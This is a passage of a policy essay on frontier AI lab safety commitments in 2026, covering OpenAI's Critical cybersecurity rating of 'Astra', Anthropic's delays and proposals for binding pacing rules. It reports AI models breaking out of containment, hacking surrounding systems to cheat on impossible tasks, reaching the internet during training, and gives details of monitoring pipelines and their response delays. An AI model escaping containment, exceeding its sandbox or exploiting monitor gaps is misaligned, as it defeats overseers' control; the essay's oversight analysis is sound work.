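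OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, which included pausing some of Astra's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for successful attempts. Models often have real tools at this stage but haven't finished their safety training, and no human looks at most of what they do.

The dates do not support attributing OpenAI's two-week pause to the Critical tier. On August 18, OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it began no later than August 4, but the company did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of August 6. OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down on August 18, but *Path to Astra* (2026), its September 1 announcement, says only that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident.

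### August 7: a level OpenAI could not rule out

In early August, OpenAI's tests showed that Astra was significantly better at programming and hacking than earlier models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities and announced this the next morning, August 7. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. These required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI also promised to test the model with government agencies and some AI safety organisations.

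OpenAI continued work that met the new rules, which by August 18 included some of Astra's training and testing. But a "significant number" of projects were still waiting to move to the new systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. It was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved.

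On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run because the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The hold on the large run, which lasted more than two weeks, is the part of the summer's slowdown that looks most like a de facto halt, since OpenAI tied the restart to a safeguard. However, the hold applied to large runs for future versions of Astra, so it delayed the next model more than the one about to go on sale, and the July break-in was part of the reason for it.

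Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April for similar reasons, but it kept using the model and announced no slowdown in development.

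The same report noted that OpenAI expected to release Astra eventually. That expectation was not improper, because a conditional requirement is supposed to end when the safeguard is ready. But on August 10 the company had only just begun to strengthen the safeguards, and it can't have known how they would perform. The people who later had to judge the safeguards knew that the company expected them to be adequate.

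### The framework beside OpenAI's conduct

| What the 2025 framework said | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and monitoring from August 7, before it had settled Astra's level |
| Halt further development until Critical safeguards and security controls have a specification | Paused Astra work that did not meet its new controls and continued work that did |
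| Have sufficient safeguards in place during development | Moved Astra work to more isolated systems and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a coming update on August 18 and rated Astra Critical on September 1, using the 2025 definition |
| Acknowledge publicly any lowering of safeguards because of a rival | Announced no such change |

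OpenAI followed most of its framework and went beyond it by acting when it could not exclude a capability, a case the framework does not cover. It told the public within a day. Anthropic used to have a rule for such cases, under which it treated a model as having crossed the threshold if it was unsure.

The exception is the instruction to halt. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and stopped parts of it, but never reported stopping all of it. It could argue that its new security rules were the missing specification, so any project that met them could continue. That is a reasonable way to run a laboratory, but it means the company was writing the standard, applying it and continuing development in the same weeks, whereas under the framework's wording the specification comes first.

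OpenAI could also argue, on formal grounds, that the instruction never applied. It covers models that reach the Critical threshold, and until September 1 OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI then announced in a single document that Astra had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. But Astra was presumably about as dangerous on August 7 as on September 1, and a rule can't stop anything if it starts to apply only on the day a company finishes complying with it. The framework also calls for extra safeguards, though not explicitly for a halt, when the company only forecasts that a model will become Critical.

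### What the monitoring cost

OpenAI's new monitoring uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass anything worrying to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's tool use and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. About an hour might therefore pass between a suspicious act and a stop, which is quick for a process that involves people but still long enough for a model like Astra to do a lot.

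The company required this monitoring in all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. On August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. This extension is one of the few measures OpenAI attributed to the Critical tier alone.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's work takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model uses to do that work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) treated this as a fifth of all computing, which is too high. If monitored work made up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total, which is still a lot for a safeguard. OpenAI's statement that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" is credible.

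Constantin also reported that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a problem for any policy built on capability thresholds, because a tier can trigger safeguards only for abilities the company has noticed. The main model in the July break-in, an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, did serious damage while below the Critical threshold. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

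### September 1: Critical, and ready for release

OpenAI based its final decision about Astra on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it found and exploited new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

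Astra's exploits in one browser and one operating system are impressive, but they don't quite meet the definition of Critical, which requires exploits of all severity levels in *many* hardened critical systems. OpenAI could have argued that two systems were not many, but it rated Astra Critical anyway and deserves credit for that.

Karnofsky had defended Anthropic's decision to drop its pause by arguing that staff will avoid declaring a threshold crossed if the declaration means a long halt. OpenAI's decision is a weak counterexample, because by September 1 the company believed its safeguards were ready, so the declaration caused no further delay. The same declaration on August 7 would have been a stronger one.

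OpenAI specified safeguards against two dangers. The first was that malicious people would use Astra to attack hardened systems. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse such requests, ran separate classifiers to catch what got through, and investigated suspicious accounts afterwards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures cover only the model's own refusals, and the other layers should stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

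The second danger was that Astra would attack something on its own initiative. OpenAI trained the model to respect security restrictions and deployed monitors that can stop a task automatically. It then ran a test modelled on the July incident, giving models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI had just experienced, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of yet.

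OpenAI judged that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the framework's test for release. It released the model later in September as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through a vetted-access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Anthropic had made a similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a cybersecurity tier.

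### A standard written after the model

OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards after Astra had neared the tier. It already had some of the components, since it had been strengthening its filters against hacking since February and its research security since July. But on August 7 it was still "implementing" stricter controls, and by August 18 it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for research. OpenAI first described the safeguards a Critical model needs, both in development and before release, when it announced that Astra was Critical.

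Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold", the score the safeguard has to reach. *Path to Astra* contains measurements but no thresholds. Readers can see that refusing 91.5 percent of requests is better than refusing 59 percent, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back at 80 percent. OpenAI promised more detail in the model's system card. But unless a company publishes its threshold before seeing the results, it is hard to tell whether the model could have failed.

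Theft of the model gets even less attention. The August 7 announcement mentions stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and the two later ones focus on containing the model and preventing misuse. None of them sets a level on RAND's scale or identifies the attackers who should be unable to steal Astra. A leading state would presumably want a model that can break into hardened systems. The framework called for Critical security controls as well as safeguards against misuse, so OpenAI could have set itself a requirement as infeasible as SL5, but it chose one it could meet within weeks.

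OpenAI also judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. It cited external as well as internal attempts to defeat them, but *Path to Astra* does not identify any outside body that agreed with its judgment. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity from its Preparedness team to senior staff in existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that its research leaders in these areas all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts could be true, but either way OpenAI was reorganising its assessments of catastrophic risk in the same month that it made the most important one so far.

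Outsiders could examine the July break-in somewhat more closely. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's investigation, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says such investigations have produced concrete lessons, but criticises them for being voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions. California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

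### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, which it had written mainly around releases. Under the existing framework, OpenAI assessed a model's abilities before deployment, prepared a report on its safeguards and decided whether to release it. Only the most dangerous models faced extra requirements during development. But the July break-in happened during internal testing, with a model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI therefore wanted to combine monitoring, alignment training and security in an approach that covered training as well as deployment. It also said it would involve outside organisations.

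This diagnosis is sensible, but it should have come before OpenAI rated and cleared Astra under the old framework. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and that expectation was the main excuse for leaving the tier blank. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

If OpenAI had written a Critical standard in 2025, it might have required more than it could deliver, as Anthropic did with protection against state attackers. A standard written after Astra will have Astra as its first example, and OpenAI seems very unlikely to adopt one that its own released model fails.

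### The pause in September

On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI got past controls meant to keep it off the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI stopped the task about two and a half hours after that.

The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese report, shows that the public learned of the pause more than a week after it began. No tier required it. OpenAI had already rated Astra and judged its safeguards sufficient, and the pause would have made just as much sense for a model rated High.

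The monitoring worked better than in July, when it had not covered the model, but staff were slow to respond. Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert fell under that rule, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

OpenAI used the eleven days to investigate the cause, and resumed after adding blocks in two independent layers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes stronger containment, which the company tests by having its best models try to break out. The models found some new paths to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, reports that the company was training its leading models offline and had built a central control that stops a research model's output within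 35 seconds of an order. That is a real improvement, but if staff in September spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster control would not have saved much time.

The September breach also bears on the decision to release Astra, but only indirectly, because the tests in *Path to Astra* measured a nearly finished model, and a model in the middle of training may behave much worse. OpenAI acknowledged in November that, during research, it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The breach is stronger evidence against OpenAI's safeguards during development, which are the other half of the Critical standard. On August 28, OpenAI had judged its new requirements good enough to restart its largest run, and 23 days later a model in one of its training environments reached the internet.

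### Safety cases before training

During this pause, on September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, built to withstand challenge, that the risk of using a system for a particular purpose is acceptable. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI wants to apply them to training itself, before deployment.

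*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI approves a training run. The team that wants to train a model writes an argument explaining how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, each of whom can veto the run.

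Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI wants a plan ready to immediately pause every run that depends on that argument. The executives responsible for a run are accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, the company should investigate how the model came to misbehave and publish the findings.

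A tier is a conditional requirement of the form (X and not-Y) → not-Z, so it has no effect until someone establishes that the model has capability X. The safety-case rule drops X, at least for frontier runs, and becomes not-Y → not-Z, meaning that a company can't train without an adequate safety argument. A company that underestimates its model, as OpenAI did in July, would still have to justify the run. The veto is also stronger than anything in the 2025 framework, where the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend and the company's leadership can decide without it.

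The weakness is that the safeguard requirement now depends on what counts as an adequate argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody predicted. Every frontier run now lacks a clear standard, as only the top tier did before. Senior OpenAI staff, some of whom are also responsible for research progress, would judge whether an argument is adequate.

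Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method carries over. Engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and then usually argue that intended use under specified conditions won't cause unacceptable harm. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. The difficulty is clear with Astra, because neither of the dangers OpenAI identified, deliberate misuse and a model acting outside its instructions, is intended use. September's breach was also a failure of the boundary. Still, a safety case could be useful long before it proves that anything is safe, because a training team that has to write down why it trusts its containment, and then answer a colleague who has been looking for holes in it, will probably find some of them sooner.

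### Whether the blank tier stopped anything

OpenAI says its framework worked as intended. By its account, it set the thresholds well before any model came near them, and when Astra did, the company slowed down, strengthened its protections and went ahead once they were sufficient. It said it had made similar preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. *Path to Astra* lists "a willingness to slow down" among the things that more capable models will require. OpenAI has also argued that others should be ready to slow down, and said it would promote international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described pausing as a competitive disadvantage.

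This account has considerable merit. The tier gave OpenAI a reason to announce an embarrassing possibility at once, and it gave people a public standard for judging the company's next move. OpenAI held back Astra projects that had not met the new controls, and it did not use the escape clause. Users got a model that was much better than its predecessor at refusing harmful requests. The hold on the largest run delayed the company, giving its competitors time they could use.

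The main argument against crediting the Critical tier is that much of what OpenAI did had other causes. The July break-in led to the two-week pause and much of the new isolation and monitoring. Another incident led to the September pause. OpenAI's High tier already required safeguards against misuse before release, so some of Astra's filters would have existed without a Critical tier. That leaves the Critical tier responsible for a partial slowdown of about three weeks, some additional monitoring and security for Astra, and tighter limits on who could use its hacking abilities. These measures are worth having, but they fall far short of "halt further development".

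It is therefore more accurate to say that OpenAI defined the missing safeguards and approved them itself than that the lack of them stopped it. The halt by the biologists of 1976 also ended when a safeguard arrived, but the National Institutes of Health had set a numerical standard for that safeguard before it certified any strain. OpenAI had no numerical standard. Its safeguards may well have been good enough, and nothing in its published account suggests that Astra caused a disaster after release. But nobody outside the company could have used the tier to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

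The 2025 framework also still doesn't specify safeguards for its Critical tiers in biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI could clear Astra quickly because it already knew roughly how to build better filters, isolated networks and monitors. The safeguard for a model that improves itself faster than its developers can follow is much less clear, and Pachocki has called for "extreme caution" about that prospect.

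## Autumn 2026: Anthropic's delays and proposals for binding conditions

The prospect of self-improving models also persuaded Anthropic's chief executive that the industry had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The July break-in at Hugging Face also made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

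He still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. In 2026 he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

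Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to coordinate with authoritarian states, but Anthropic could not do either alone. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced delays at Anthropic and outlined a law to govern the pace of the whole industry.

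### Four delays

Anthropic had delayed four different things, and press reports tended to confuse them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on a paused release and on a model with restricted internal use, and applied the six-week delay to both. That delay applied to a later model, which Anthropic had not begun training.

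| What Anthropic put off | Missing safeguard | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse filters good enough for more capable models | Better filters |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Completion of that work |
| Pre-training of the next model, from November to January | Tighter security for the weights, and better alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest |
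| Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | None in particular | The passing of 14 days |

The pause in releases works like a conditional requirement. Anthropic had the models but held them back because it found that its filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Outsiders will have trouble telling whether the improved filters meet that standard, because it is the company's internal judgment.

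Restricting internal use went further than Anthropic had gone in April, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but used it widely itself. Amodei described the internal restriction in the past tense, so it may have ended by the time he wrote.

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no particular incident or concern had led to the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay comes closest to a de facto halt, and it rightly addresses security before the company has trained a model worth stealing. But the word "satisfied" is ambiguous, since it could mean security against leading states or a modest improvement on what Anthropic had in November.

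Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on schedule whether or not a safeguard is ready. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the commitment, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". For two weeks after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. This keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one and gives people some time to study it first. Anthropic called the wait an experiment.

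Anthropic judges all of this itself, and no tier in its policy appears to have required any of it. The policy commits Anthropic to keeping its filters against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, but Amodei complained that more capable models need something better.

It is less clear whether the policy's remaining pause rule applied. That rule covers a model that compresses two years of AI progress into one. According to ABC News, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. That is close to the threshold, although the policy counts overall progress, not only performance on well-specified tasks. Even if a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to wait only if it had clear evidence that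 no rival would soon follow, and Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What the delays cost

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" for the same reason. A company a few months ahead gives up a good part of its lead by waiting that long, and he said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day to close at $106.45, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's share price is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay, especially as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. Still, this short delay evidently did not frighten Anthropic's shareholders, although Karnofsky had argued in February that pausing alone would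 help its rivals raise money.

Reassigning staff may set Anthropic back more than the delay itself. The company had moved dozens of technical employees from building and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Those people can't spend the six weeks improving the next model, so their reassignment is a more convincing sign of a change in priorities than the start date of a training run.

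The most publicized of Anthropic's delays, a six-week postponement of pre-training, may also slow AI the least. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated its effect with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He calculated that it delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over the research.

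A 14-day wait to use a new model delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers keep using the old model in the meantime. Suppose a company's research runs 1.3 times as fast with its old model as it would without AI, and 1.5 times as fast with its new one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken about 12 days with the new one (14 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5), so the company loses about 2 days. It loses a little more with each new model, so the wait seriously slows research only after several generations.

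Lifland's figures shouldn't be given much weight, because they are medians from very wide distributions and he favours much stricter limits than Amodei does. But even if they are taken at face value, six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and Amodei had written in September that a year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

### Two routes to slower development

Amodei's outline for a law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a longer version of Anthropic's own wait. It would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

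He saw two ways to slow development further. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Johnson, Amodei was open to both but more enthusiastic about the thresholds, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology.

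A limit on computing slows a company with excellent safeguards as much as a company with none, whereas a threshold rule lets the company with the safeguards proceed. This is the old argument for conditional requirements, and it is a good one when the safeguard is achievable, as it was at ASL-3.

One advantage of a limit on computing is that it can be measured. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing on making models more capable and 4 percent on other research, which includes safety. Under a limit, capability work falls to 19 percent and other research rises to 11 percent, while much of the rest goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027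 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, which they think is probably not enough.

Lifland prefers this route, and one reason to agree with him is that it depends less on disputed judgments about risk. He thinks that, given the state of risk assessment, decisions about blocking a model will unavoidably involve such judgments. With a cap, an auditor can count hours of chip use, but would still have to decide which work makes models more capable. OpenAI's 2023 exception for "safety-enhancing" work left that line vague too. A company could also get more progress from the computing it was allowed. A cap still looks like the better stopgap, because a legislature can set a 15 percent limit in law now, while nobody can yet specify the safeguards a self-improving model needs.

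### A government body that could block a model

Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block commercial releases, as well as internal training and use, if a model presents an unacceptable risk to the public. He suggested that new legislation could assign the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body, to decide when a pause is warranted. A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

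This would address the most persistent weakness of the company policies, that each company judges its own models and safeguards, by moving that judgment outside the company, as the American rules of the 1970s did. A statute would also cover every American developer, so companies could no longer use a careless domestic rival as an excuse, and they couldn't amend the statute themselves. The power over internal training would go beyond the European Union's powers, which apply only to its own market.

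Lifland supports giving the government this power even though he expects many huge problems with it. He thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

Amodei also wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). States could go further in most areas, for example by requiring a halt that the federal agency had not ordered. He would also leave existing liability in place, so a company that followed the federal law could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points.

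The evaluators already inside Anthropic are a smaller step towards outside judgment. Johnson reports that they come from METR, the biological-risk organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In September Amodei assigned them to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have capital rules to enforce, while an evaluator judging whether Anthropic has earned the right to begin training in January has only the company's commitment that it will be satisfied before it starts.

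### A limit relative to people

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The idea of limiting how intelligent a model may be had been circulating for some weeks. After attending a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders in Berkeley in early October, Newton (2026) described the idea in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* as a new front in the debate over slowing AI.

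OpenAI's version combines a stop line with a conditional requirement. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, because they think we might be unable to control something vastly beyond our understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. So even a company that had solved alignment could reach the limit. But the limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show at each threshold that they had enough safeguards to continue.

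To measure progress towards the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If the model assigned probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that assigned each correct piece a probability of one in eight scores 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published how its own scores changed over time.

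A shared text-prediction score would make it harder for a company to deny that its model had improved. It would be a less reliable measure of danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. It is also unclear how to convert the score into a distance from human intelligence. OpenAI would use other tests too, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

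Perplexity could help determine when a model has reached a threshold, but not whether the safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not settle that question either. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it lies or what evidence a developer would need to pass. Constantin adds that the proposal names no one to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules.

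A joint body might eventually supply the missing standard. 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, a Chinese report from September, that Altman wanted the leading companies to set up a standards organisation without waiting for the government, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already in talks about one. He also wanted other companies to write safety cases before major training runs, as OpenAI had begun to do. Companies know the most about what is feasible, so their help would be valuable. But they would be writing the rule for when they have to stop and, like any single company, would have reason to choose a standard they could already meet.

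### What the White House accord requires

President Trump and six executives had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Amodei, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia all signed. The two-page text calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

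- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

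The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

None of these terms requires a company to stop. The closest is the requirement to remedy problems, but a company could keep training while it did so. The terms also set no capability threshold. This is an improvement in one respect, because the controls apply even to a model whose abilities the company has underestimated, as OpenAI had done before July. But without a threshold or a required level of protection, a missing safeguard can't trigger a halt. Google, Meta and xAI had gone further at Seoul in 2024, where their promises included stopping.

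The accord's outside auditor is an improvement over most company policies, but the agreement is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though the text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called the agreement morally binding but told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

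### The standard nobody has written

Amodei's proposal would fix much of what went wrong with the company policies. Someone other than the developer would decide, the decision would be binding, and domestic competitors would face the same rule. But the proposal does not describe the "corresponding improvements" that would let a company continue. On that point it is no more specific than Anthropic's 2023 policy was about ASL-4, and that policy at least included a guess.

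An unwritten safeguard standard is less dangerous when an outsider will write it, but much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If Congress creates the rule and a model reaches a threshold before the agency has written a standard, training halts if developers need permission to train, but goes ahead if the agency must first prove that the risk is unacceptable. Amodei's wording on the government's power to block models fits the second, weaker arrangement, though his description of pacing could support either.

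The stricter arrangement can be very strong, and has halted new nuclear plants in California for fifty years. Altman and Brockman also put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that the safeguards are adequate before passing a threshold, but they don't say who would judge the evidence. A law that combined their burden of proof with Amodei's agency would be much stronger than either proposal, but also much harder to pass, because a slow agency could then stop the industry by not acting.

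The waiting period is the most fully specified part of either proposal because it contains a number. Its weak point is that it applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger it. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

Shortly before the two November proposals, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what [pacing] means" or how to implement it. He warned that if nobody worked out the mechanisms in advance, policymakers would eventually turn to a flawed version. Amodei's essay partly answers this. Legislators could write its agency and waiting period into a bill, but the essay leaves out a central part of the rule on safeguards.

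### How much slowing is enough

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that companies are not close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but gave no test for deciding that.

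Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to attract staff and customers, but he admits that leading the field also accelerates it. Mowshowitz considers the safety standard at the top of Anthropic's race still "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the benefit of spreading it doesn't justify the acceleration. Other critics have gone further, and Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

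Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause somewhere between a six-week delay and a permanent halt. One leading company would stop its capabilities research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move the staff to alignment and products. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training. Irving argues that this might be easier to arrange than a promise to pause only if others do, because such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Anthropic has moved some of its staff as he suggests, but it hasn't stopped its capabilities research.

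The opposing worry is that whoever slows down will fall behind. OpenAI wrote that its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argued for shared rules so that cautious companies aren't put at a disadvantage. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, which is partly why he finds pacing more promising. Amodei also worries about losing ground to authoritarian states, and gives this as a reason not to pause at all. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States could still slow down moderately, because it has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

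Whether that answer works depends on the length of the slowdown. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, the country would still be ahead after a 60-to-90-day waiting period, which Lifland expects to delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months. The 15 percent cap on computing would cause a delay of roughly a year and use up the whole lead. Lifland's slowdown of many years would need China's agreement, and so far the cooperation Amodei can cite is a hotline for reporting incidents.

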